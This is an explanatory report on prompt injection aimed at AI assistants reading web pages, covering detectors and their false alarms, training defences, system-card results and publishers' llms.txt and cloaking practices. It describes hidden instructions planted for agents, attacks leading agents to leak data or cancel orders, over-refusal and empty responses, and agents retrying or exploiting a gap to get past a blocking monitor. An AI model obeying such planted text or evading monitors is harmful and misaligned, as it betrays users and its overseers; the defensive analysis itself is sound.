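Perplexity has published the most detail. Besides the classifier and 25 patterns in its browser agent, its researchers describe a design in which software checks any content that might include text from outsiders, such as web pages, e-mails and uploaded files. The check runs while the agent plans its next step, which reduces the delay. The software splits long pages into chunks and blocks the whole page if it flags any of them. It then sends the agent a notice of the block without the attack text, so that the agent doesn't follow the instruction while trying to explain it. Uncertain cases can go to a slower, more capable model.

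In June 2025, Google said it was introducing classifiers to detect malicious instructions in material such as emails and files. When a user asks its Gemini assistant about this material, the classifiers filter out the harmful content, and the user may see a notice that Google has blocked something. These filters apply to the Gemini app and Google's office products, such as Gmail and Docs. The announcement doesn't cover how Google Search ranks or removes web pages.

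Zhang and colleagues summarise what OpenAI and Anthropic reported about their 2025 models. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore instructions in web pages and limited the model's live connections after it used a tool, to reduce the risk of leaks. Anthropic combined training with detecting attacks and responding to them. Zhang and colleagues don't specify what kinds of detector the two companies use, and neither does OpenAI when it mentions automated scanning.

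By April 2026, Google was using phrase patterns, trained classifiers and language models together to detect injected instructions in its office products. When its staff or outside researchers find a new attack, Google generates variations of it, retrains the classifiers on some and tests them on others. It also simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence. Gavish reports that Gemini has become much better at ignoring injected instructions but gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't compare Google's filters with the detectors in published tests.

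## How often are harmless pages mistaken for attacks?

A harmless page can contain the same words as an attack. Suppose a blogger reviewing a kettle advises readers to ignore the manufacturer's descaling instructions and use vinegar. A detector that associates "ignore" and "instructions" with prompt injection may flag the review, and the user may never see it.

### Innocent text that looks like an injection

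Articles about prompt injection are the most obvious case, because they quote attacks to explain them. In its scan of the web, Google found many of its search phrases in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Some of these articles also address AI systems directly. Unit 42's report on live attacks opens with a "directive for AI agents" to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. Although the notice is meant to protect readers, it is also an instruction to a model from a web page.

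Software documentation can also be mistaken for an attack. Trinder (2026), a developer advocate at Microsoft, argues that an AI agent has usually settled on a plan before it reads the documentation. He advises authors to state that the plan will fail, but only where the agent's usual approach really does. Because such a warning is meant to stop the agent from carrying out its plan, it is hard to tell from an injection by its form alone. Some tools penalise sites for not addressing agents. Mintlify's *Platform Claude*, an automated review of the documentation for Anthropic's developer platform, marks the site down because the checker found no note directing agents to the llms.txt file.

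People disagree about which of these notes are legitimate. In April 2026, Sarah Wooders copied a technical specification for her agent to read and found that the copied text included agent instructions that were invisible on the web page. The rtrvr.ai team's *Protocol vs. Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Mintlify, the documentation company that hosted the page, had added them to collect feedback from agents. The team promotes its own way for websites to communicate with agents, so it had a reason to emphasize the episode. A detector that flagged the text would have found a hidden instruction, but not one that was obviously meant to cause harm.

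Copyright and privacy notices raise the same problem. Khodayari and colleagues labelled 2,051 instructions as protecting copyright and 2,141 as protecting personal information, and counted all of these as injections. Someone who considers a request not to train on a page harmless would count some of them as false alarms. The copyright and privacy instructions can't simply be subtracted from the count, because many of them also include demands for nonsense.

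### How many matches in the web scans were harmless

Google reports that most matches from a simple phrase search were benign, but gives no number. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 of their 31,206 matches, or 49%.

That percentage makes phrase lists look better than they are. Nearly all the matches from Censys and Shodan passed, but about three-quarters of those were in response headers, which the researchers didn't review. In the Common Crawl data, 43% of matches passed, but only about 30% did when headers were excluded.

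The result is worse for website owners, because a filter that relied on the list alone would have wrongly flagged pages on 714 of the 999 hosts where listed phrases appeared in the Common Crawl data. Only the other 285 hosts had a confirmed injection.

The best evidence from a product in use comes from pages that Perplexity's browser agent read. To build BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues started with 1,092,957 distinct pages that the company's filters had flagged. Only 58,036 of these (5.3%) passed a vote by models on whether the page contained a real injection.

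Nearly half of the pages came from the phrase patterns, so this percentage doesn't measure the accuracy of Perplexity's classifier. But the classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages before the researchers removed duplicates. Even if those pages included every confirmed injection, at most about one flag in ten was correct. That share could be somewhat higher if the voting models rejected real injections. Perplexity may have set the classifier to flag doubtful pages because a missed attack on an agent can do serious harm.

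### Why a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms

Attacks are so rare that a filter can flag far more harmless pages than attacks, even if its error rate on harmless pages is small. For example, SearchInject, the search filter from Zhou and colleagues, detects about 80% of attacks and wrongly flags about 0.6% of harmless pages.

Suppose a detector with these rates checks a million pages, of which 8 contain an injection, as in the Common Crawl data. It catches about 6 of the 8. It also flags 0.6% of the other 999,992, or about 6,000 harmless pages, so only about one flag in 940 is correct.

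In general, if *p* is the share of pages with an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The detector is the same in every row of this table, and only the share of injected pages changes:

| Pages with an injection | Attacks caught per million pages | Harmless pages flagged per million pages | Flags that are right |
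|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million | 6 | 6,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 5,994 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 5,940 | 57% |
| 1 in 10 | 80,000 | 5,400 | 94% |

The example combines rates from different settings. SearchInject's rates come from scientific abstracts and attacks the researchers made, while the figure of 8 in a million comes from an archive of ordinary web pages. The filter would probably perform differently on the open web. Nobody has published the share of injected pages among the results assistants receive, so it isn't clear which row is closest to the truth.

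If 8 in a million pages are attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 6 in a million for half of the flags to be right. That is roughly 940 times lower than SearchInject's rate. Current tests are too small to show whether a detector achieves this. BrowseSafe++'s test set has 9,175 harmless pages, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 109 in a million.

Individual users are affected less than these figures suggest, because a filter can let most pages through even if most of its flags are wrong. With 43 pages per prompt, as in the ChatGPT logs, a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.6% would wrongly remove at least one page for about 23% of prompts, if its mistakes were independent of each other. GPT-6 Astra would wrongly remove about 6 of the 43 pages at its false alarm rate in BrowseSafe++, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would remove about 29. The last two estimates may be too high,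 because the harmless pages in BrowseSafe++ are cleaned copies of pages that had contained an injection, and they may look more suspicious than most.

### Tests of over-detection

Many collections of injections can't be used to measure false alarms because, as *MPIDetector* (2026) points out, they contain no harmless text. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced an early test for false alarms, NotInject, made up of harmless prompts with words that are common in injections. The paper calls flagging such prompts "over-defense", and shows two well-known detectors, one from ProtectAI and one from Meta, flagging an innocent sentence that contains the word "ignore".

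Recent filters do fairly well on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.5%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. Each group has only 113 prompts, so 3.5% is four mistakes. A filter that never flags anything would also get a perfect score.

Newer tests place the trigger words in more natural text. *CAPTURE* (2025) puts them in harmless requests for particular settings, such as questions about films or shares. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) has 872 harmless prompts from public collections and 600 that its creators wrote. It separates prompts that merely sound like instructions from prompts about AI, which helps show whether a detector reacts to the wording or the subject.

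All of these tests use prompts like those a user might type, and a detector that handles them well can still fail on other material. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the text that an agent's tools return, such as calendar entries, bank transactions and customer records. Liu replayed the correct steps for each task in AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated environments for testing agents. There were no attacks, so every flag was a false alarm. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any text the task needed.

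The table shows six of the detectors. "Ordinary text" means passages from e-mails, educational web pages and README files, which describe software projects.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo text flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench text flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
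| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

PIGuard's results are the most surprising. Its developers designed it to avoid over-defense, but it gave its maximum score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. It gave the same scores as the detector from the InjecGuard paper on every text that Liu tried. NotInject tests for mistakes caused by suspicious words, but many of PIGuard's mistakes seem to come from formatting. It flagged 24.6% of README passages, which are full of tables, badges and links, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the formatting code.

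Removing a web page's formatting doesn't reliably reduce false alarms. In BrowseSafe++, converting pages from HTML to Markdown reduced GPT-5.4 nano's false alarm rate from 48% to 29%, but raised BrowseSafe-Guard's from 1.4% to 7.4%. Detectors seem to work best on text in the form they were trained on, which is also how Liu explains much of the variation in detection.

A developer can reduce false alarms by making a detector less sensitive, but some detectors then offer almost no protection. When Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of harmless AgentDojo text, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the attacks there and Horizon-Labs caught 82.2%. Liu's agents worked with tidy simulated records, so the detectors could rank differently on real web pages.

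### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does with the page. SearchInject replaces it with the next search result, which does little harm when many pages can answer the user's question. But if the user pasted in the address of a particular page, they get nothing they asked for when that page is withheld.

When a harmless page is removed, its publisher loses the reader and any chance of a citation. Zhou and colleagues warn that a low average can hide repeated removals of the same publisher's pages. A false alarm rate of 0.6% could mean that every site loses one page in 167, or that a few sites lose nearly all of theirs. Security blogs are at risk of the second pattern because most of their articles use the same vocabulary.

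Publishers can also lose readers because of refusals. In BrowseSafe++, Claude Fable 5.1 flagged 6.5% of the harmless HTML pages on which it gave a verdict, but the rate rises to 23.6% if its refusals count as flags.

An agent can also stop mid-task and ask the user. Liu treats this as the same as dropping the text, because the user loses the task either way. That seems too strict, since a user who can see the message about the updated password will probably tell the agent to carry on. But PIGuard would make an agent stop to ask in a fifth or more of its tasks, and an agent that asks that often saves the user much less work.

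Removing only the suspicious passage would work for the first kettle blog, but it works badly for a tutorial about prompt injection, because the flagged passages are the examples the user wanted to read. The assistant may still cite the tutorial, but its summary leaves out the main content.

Keeping the page and adding a warning lets the user judge. However, if most flags are wrong, most warnings will be too, and users will probably learn to ignore them. Each false warning also places an accusation beside an innocent publisher's name. Even in the favourable case where 1 page in 100 contains an injection, 43% of the flagged pages in the example above would be harmless.

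The software can also let the model read the page but prevent it from acting afterwards, such as by buying something or sending a message. For a simple question, this doesn't harm an innocent publisher, and the user still gets an answer. But it stops the agent from following an installation guide when the user wants it to, and it doesn't prevent a biased recommendation like the one the first kettle blogger wants.

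### Whether a publisher can find out

A publisher will rarely learn that an assistant's filter has flagged a page. The notices that Perplexity and Google describe go to the agent or the user, not to the website. Users may not be warned either. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested a page with a real hidden instruction, and only three of the twelve assistants warned the user.

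A missing citation is weak evidence that an assistant mistook a page for an attack, because assistants don't cite most of the pages their searches return. The website's records can show that an AI system fetched the page, but not what the system did with it. There are few published cases of a consumer assistant rejecting a particular harmless page, perhaps because such rejections are hard to detect.

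A search penalty is easier to notice if the page disappears from ordinary results. Bing's original rule against prompt injection, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*, listed demotion and removal as possible penalties. The newer wording, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, adds reduced eligibility to support AI answers. This is harder to detect because a page could lose eligibility and keep its ordinary ranking. Neither quoted passage mentions a notice to the owner or a right of appeal.

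Publishers sometimes learn that a page has been taken for an attack because a person complains. *Prompt Injection Experiment* describes a web page with an instruction in tiny white text that only recorded which AI systems obeyed it. After eleven days, an unknown third party reported the page to the hosting provider as a policy violation, and the experiment had to stop. The report was accurate because the page did contain an injection, even though the instruction was harmless.

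ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for AI agents, is more open about its flags. In May 2026 its scanner marked an add-on as containing suspicious injection text. The public notice in ClawHub's *Agent Docs* (2026) quotes the passage and explains that it isn't evidence of an attack, because it gives an example of a risk and then advice on how to avoid it. The add-on's author and anyone thinking of installing it can see which words caused the flag.

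## What do assistants do with injected instructions they have read?

If no filter catches the kettle blog, the hidden line reaches the model with the rest of the review. The model may obey it and recommend Brand K, ignore it silently, or ignore it and tell the user. Developers publish rules against obeying such lines, train their models to follow those rules, and test how often the training fails.

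### The rule that developers publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how its models should behave. At its core is a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text from web pages has no authority by default, so an instruction in a kettle review ranks below even a casual request from the user. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

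Anthropic takes the same position in its constitution for Claude, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't simply carry them out, but should consider their presence when deciding how to help.

An assistant that treats an instruction as information can still use it. If software documentation tells readers to install version 2 because version 1 no longer works, a good assistant will use that command, because the user wants software that works. Even the kettle blogger's line is informative, since it suggests that the blogger has a reason to favour Brand K and that the rest of the review deserves less trust. A model that skipped every command couldn't summarise a recipe, which is mostly commands. Applying the rule therefore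 requires judging what the user wants, which models learn to do mostly from examples.

### How models learn the rule

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described an early method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked instructions by who gave them, generated training examples in which a lower-ranked text conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. For web pages, they assumed for simplicity that every instruction in a search result was illegitimate. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some types absent from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests. Treating every instruction on a page as illegitimate would be too strict for the documentation example, where the user benefits if the model follows the page's recommendations.

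A ranking is useful only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from. Developers therefore mark outside text, for example by putting markers before and after it or by inserting an unusual character between its words. Microsoft calls its version "spotlighting". Marking takes little effort and works with an existing model. But if the markers are made of ordinary characters, anyone writing a page can type them too, and the model may then mistake part of the page for the user's request.

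*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by reserving certain markers for the application. Software deletes any copies of them from the outside text before the model reads it. The researchers also trained models on examples in which the outside text contained an instruction and the correct answer ignored it and completed the user's task. This comes closer to the separate channels that protect a database, but it still depends on how well the model has learned to keep the user's instructions separate from the outside text.

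*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) kept StruQ's reserved markers but changed the training. StruQ's training shows the model only the right answer, while SecAlign's shows it two answers to the same input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely. In the researchers' tests, models trained this way withstood stronger attacks than StruQ's models did. In 2025, Meta released models with a version of this defence for anyone to download.

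A model trained on a fixed set of attacks may not cope with new ones, so OpenAI now uses a model called GPT-Red to invent them. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red practises against other models that try to resist, and both sides improve. OpenAI then trains its products on the attacks. The training also has to preserve their ability to complete legitimate tasks, because a model could resist every injection by refusing to read web pages.

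OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public attack competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The security company Gray Swan led that study with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in the United States and Britain. GPT-Red, which had not been trained on those scenarios, found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. Tests that use a fixed set of attacks generally underestimate how often attackers succeed when they can adapt to a particular model.

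### What 100 real instructions did to 13 models

Most tests use attacks that researchers wrote, but Khodayari and colleagues used instructions they had collected from real web pages. They removed duplicates, chose 100 of the remaining instructions at random, and took one page for each. They gave 13 models every page in four forms and asked for summaries, which made 5,200 runs. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had obeyed the instruction and whether it had pointed the instruction out.

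The models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The form of the page made a large difference:

| Form of the page | Runs in which the model obeyed | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the structure lost in plain text. HTML shows the model that an instruction is inside a comment or styled to be invisible. This fits the BrowseSafe++ finding that detectors missed more attacks after the researchers converted HTML to a simpler format.

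The errors make the lower rates harder to interpret. HTML and raw responses are much longer than plain text, and some were too long for a model to process at once, so it produced no usable summary. Because a failed run can't count as obedience, Khodayari and colleagues warn against treating the low rates as evidence of resistance.

Failed runs don't explain most of the gap, however. Without them, the rate would be about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still far below the 3.9% for plain text. This correction is rough because small models followed the instructions most often and were also the most likely to fail on long pages.

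The rate for plain text may be too low. Many instructions in the collection came from response headers, which only the raw response includes. If the sample contained any of these, the models never received them in the other three forms, but those runs still counted as the model not obeying.

The type of model mattered too. In this table, "closed" models are ones that outsiders can use but not download, such as OpenAI's GPT models.

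| Models | Runs | Obeyed | Pointed out the injection | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

On plain text, small models obeyed the injected instructions 8.0% of the time, and the other groups did so between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time. The large open models obeyed slightly more often than the medium ones, but the difference was 14 runs against 12 and could be chance.

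In about 70% of their runs, the closed models neither obeyed the instruction nor mentioned it. The user got a proper summary but didn't learn that the page contained a message for the assistant. In six runs, a model recognised the instruction and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German or by producing the requested output along with a warning about the page.

These rates may be a poor guide to what would happen with the kettle blog. Many real instructions demand something unrelated to the user's request, such as random numbers, so the model can easily notice the conflict and researchers can easily tell whether it complied. An instruction to recommend Brand K fits into an answer about which kettle to buy. The researchers also tested models without the standing instructions and other safeguards of a commercial assistant. And because they removed duplicates, an instruction found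 on one page was as likely to be selected as one found on hundreds.

### Results in system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes two tests of indirect injection. In the first, which used GPT-Red's attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of them, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of successful attacks fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

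Gray Swan ran the second test with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still a clear improvement, but only about threefold. This result is probably the better guide to attacks from strangers, because OpenAI also used GPT-Red's methods to train Astra, and a model should do best against the kind of attack it was trained on.

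The two results for Astra are somewhat closer than they look. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, about 3% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts. A card that reports only the success rate per attempt will always look better than one that reports the rate over several attempts.

The figures below vary with the model, the setting and the number of attempts. Cross (2026) reported the figure for GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, and VentureBeat took the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 card.

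| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own test | Rate per attempt | 3.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's own test | Rate per attempt | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | Rate per attempt | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding tasks | 200 | 0% |
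| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |

This table could support calling Opus 4.6 either perfectly safe or badly exposed. The model's results also show that the success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the rate per attempt alone. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed well before the 200th. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so evidently every attempt failed in about a fifth of the cases, while in others an attack succeeded quickly.

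GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra belong to the same family, but attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol. Cross also reports that Sol scored 97.13% against injections in outside content, which is the relevant score for web pages. Sol's higher score of 99.99% measures resistance to direct injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

A model's high score on one set of planted instructions is little guide to how it will handle another. OpenAI built a simulated message board that an agent could find during a browsing task, and filled it with instructions to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had resisted 96% of GPT-Red's attacks, followed the board's instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read or posted on the board in 27% of runs but never followed its instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour,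 so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often the model follows such instructions in ordinary use.

Comparisons over time are difficult because the tests change. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests, including one that covered search, because recent models nearly always pass them. Anthropic's claim that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6 rests partly on a new benchmark. The company also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark, but that ranking can change with the next model or set of attacks. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 has its own section on injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

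The tests also measure the wrong harm for someone who only wants a kettle recommendation. Gray Swan tests whether attacks can make an agent steal or delete data, compromise a system or spend money. An assistant could resist all of these attacks and still praise Brand K a little more than it deserves.

### Small tests of assistants and models

Anyone can test a few assistants by putting a hidden instruction on a page and asking them to read it. Such tests, including Search Engine World's test of twelve assistants, are useful illustrations because they involve the products that people use. But testing one page with one wording can't establish how often an assistant fails, and the company that runs the assistant may change its model or filters soon afterward.

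An attack on an AI agent can harm people who never spoke to it, a kind of failure that averages hide. When OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI-powered vending machine in its office, GPT-Red changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders, The Decoder reported. This single demonstration is not enough to calculate a failure rate.

The security company Reco found that two Claude models with similar safety scores behaved very differently. Opus 4.8 usually described the injected instruction and explained why it wouldn't comply. Fable 5 returned an empty response in 61% of the tests, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Reco sells security products and designed the test itself, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Even so, a score that counts only obedience has the same flaw as the low rates for long HTML pages, because a model that returns nothing passes, even though the user with the kettle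 question would get no recommendation.

### Why providers also limit what an agent can do

Even if assistants rarely follow injected instructions, an attacker can still succeed because one page can reach many agents. If an attack worked 0.21% of the time and 10,000 agents read the page, about 21 of them would follow its instructions. The consequences depend on what those agents can access. George Chalhoub, an assistant professor at University College London, told Fortune (2025) that a hijacked agent could extract e-mails, steal personal data or get hold of passwords.

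Providers therefore try to limit the damage from successful injections. OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access, Fortune reported. An agent without access to a user's e-mail, for example, can't forward it. In February 2026, OpenAI also added an "Elevated Risk" label that warns ChatGPT users before potentially dangerous actions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

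OpenAI's agents also receive a confirmation policy, which tells them when to stop and ask the user. The Astra card reports tests of this policy in simulated office work, where ambiguous requests and complicated permissions make mistakes likely. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions in the relevant tests from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It made little difference to Astra's overall rate of harmful outcomes (3.4% without the policy, 3.0% with it) or to its rate of data leaks (4.3% without, 4.5% with). These tests covered many kinds of mistakes, so the figures don't measure how well the policy would stop an injection.

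A confirmation policy is also an instruction to the model, and an injection can lead a model to disregard its instructions. Rules in ordinary software don't have this weakness, because the software doesn't interpret what the page says. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that applications check every action against what the user is authorised to do, and that a person approve all payments, data exports and uses of passwords.

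Some products use a second model to check an agent's actions before they run. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this model reviews certain commands that would run outside a restricted area and can block them. OpenAI tested what agents do after a command is blocked. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited a gap in a badly configured version of the check. Astra made no such attempts.

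## How do website owners and marketers adapt to AI readers?

Some website owners want AI assistants to read and cite their pages, while others want to keep assistants out or charge for access. Marketers call the pursuit of citations generative engine optimisation (GEO) or answer engine optimisation (AEO). Their methods range from tidying a page's headings to planting a message in an assistant's memory.

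### Clearer pages

The simplest method is to make a page easier to read. Search Engine Journal reported that Microsoft named generative engine optimization (GEO) as a legitimate practice when it rewrote its Bing guidelines in February 2026. Microsoft advises owners to state facts directly, use names consistently, keep each page to one topic and put the essentials near the top, but it doesn't promise that this will earn a citation.

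Google gives partly different advice in its guide to generative AI features, published on 15 May 2026. It recommends clear headings and original material, such as a first-hand review, but tells owners they don't need to split content into small pieces, rewrite it for AI systems or add special markup. A blogger who follows Bing's advice might give each kettle its own page, but Google says there is no ideal page length and that its systems can find the relevant part of a page on several topics.

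Independent tests support a more basic precaution: putting important text in the page's HTML. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) planted unique codes in test pages and asked search services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. None of the three could read text that appeared only after a browser ran the page's JavaScript. They also didn't read JSON-LD, a block of structured facts included in about 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked. Google says it can process JavaScript, so OpenAI's software might miss a kettle review loaded by JavaScript that Google Search can read.

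### llms.txt

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of Answer.AI, proposed llms.txt in September 2024. The file gives a language model the site's name, a short summary and a list of links with notes, so the model doesn't have to work through the whole site.

Estimates of how many sites have an llms.txt file depend on the sites counted. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, found the file on 28% of domains that use analytics from Ahrefs, which sells search optimisation tools. Ahrefs customers probably care more about such files than most site owners do. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found one at about 12% of the addresses it sampled.

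Many site owners probably didn't write their own file. Common Crawl traced 68% of the 584,107 files it analysed to templates, and the website builder Wix alone produced 41%. The file is supposed to list useful links, but 23% contained none.

AI systems rarely read llms.txt files. In Linehan's data, 97% of the files received no requests in May 2026. The other 3%, about 1,100 files, received roughly 22,000 requests, of which named AI tools made 19.5%. Bots that fetch pages for AI search made only 1.1%, fewer than Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. No AI bot requested the file from a site that didn't have one, so AI systems don't seem to look for it unprompted. Complete SEO's *Are AI bots actually reading llms.txt files?* reports similar results from 6,455 domains. Even the bot most likely to request the file did so on only a small fraction of the sites it crawled. These results run against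 the company's commercial interest, since it makes a plugin that generates llms.txt files.

Google's guide lists llms.txt among the things owners can ignore. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google added a note on 15 June saying the file neither helps nor harms a site's visibility, because Google Search ignores it. But Google also added a test for llms.txt to Lighthouse, its tool for checking the quality of web pages, at about the time the guide appeared. According to the Lighthouse documentation, agents may take longer to work out how a site is organised without the file.

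The two positions conflict less than they seem to. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s llms.txt Guidance Depends On Which Product You Ask*, the Lighthouse test is experimental and concerns agents that operate a browser, not search. If a site has no llms.txt, Lighthouse marks the test "not applicable" instead of counting the missing file as a fault. Google's John Mueller called the file a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools that read software documentation, which fits the requests from Claude Code.

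Some owners use llms.txt to persuade AI models. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, found about 70 popular sites whose llms.txt contains instructions to describe the site in a certain way, prefer its pages to outside sources, or recommend its products. Other owners use the file to refuse access, which doesn't work because crawlers consult robots.txt instead. Common Crawl found 32 llms.txt files that listed its crawler as barred, but none of the 31 sites it could check blocked the crawler in robots.txt.

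### Markdown copies

Some sites also offer agents a Markdown copy of each page, so they don't have to process the HTML. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for many sites, introduced a service for this in February 2026. The advertising company Mobian told Digiday that about 15% of brands run such pages. Mobian makes Markdown pages for publishers, so it benefits if the practice looks popular.

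Offering a Markdown copy of a page can prevent an AI assistant from reading it. In tests by Chen, Canini and colleagues, OpenAI's software downloaded pages labelled as Markdown but rejected them as an unsupported type. It read the same text when the server labelled it as HTML or plain text. A site can avoid this problem by sending Markdown only to visitors that specifically request it.

### Asking for permission to be respected

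AI companies use separately named programs for different jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot builds a search index, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when it is needed to answer a user's question. A website owner can therefore use robots.txt to refuse training while still letting the site appear in answers.

Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 startups on 7 October 2026 and found that 82% named no AI crawler, 3.2% blocked at least one training crawler and 0.5% blocked a search crawler. Startups want people to find them, so these figures are weak evidence about newspapers or shops. Popular sites have more rules for AI crawlers. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites mentioned GPTBot, though a rule can allow a crawler as well as block it. Chen, Chen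 and Karray found that 13% of popular sites blocked training crawlers and 7% blocked software such as ChatGPT-User.

Newer signals let owners be more specific. Content-Signal, a line Cloudflare introduced in September 2025, lets them state separate preferences for search, AI answers and training. Mehri and colleagues found it on 26 of the 569 startup sites. For individual pages, Bing offers one tag that keeps a page out of Copilot's answers and another that limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet.

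These signals are requests that AI services can ignore. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of consent and payment, describes robots.txt as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". Chen, Canini and colleagues examined the logs of their own test sites to see which services check the file. Anthropic's software had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's never requested it. The researchers saw no request they could link to xAI, whose software identifies itself as an ordinary browser.

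The test sites' robots.txt files allowed every crawler, so the logs contain no rule violations. But software that never reads robots.txt can't follow its rules. OpenAI says these rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each request. The robots.txt standard covers crawlers and doesn't address requests started by a person.

### Blocking and charging

An owner who wants to do more than ask can have the server refuse the visitor. Chen, Chen and Karray measured this in October 2026 by sending the same requests to 4,705 popular sites and changing only the name the visitor gave. The table shows how many sites refused each name but served the same page to a visitor calling itself Chrome.

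| Name given | Sites that refused |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% |

Most of this blocking doesn't show up in robots.txt. When a site refused software that fetches pages for users, its robots.txt had no rule against that software in 88% of cases. The delivery companies Cloudflare and Akamai serve about half of the sites but account for three-quarters of the refusals, so a few companies' settings matter more than individual owners' decisions.

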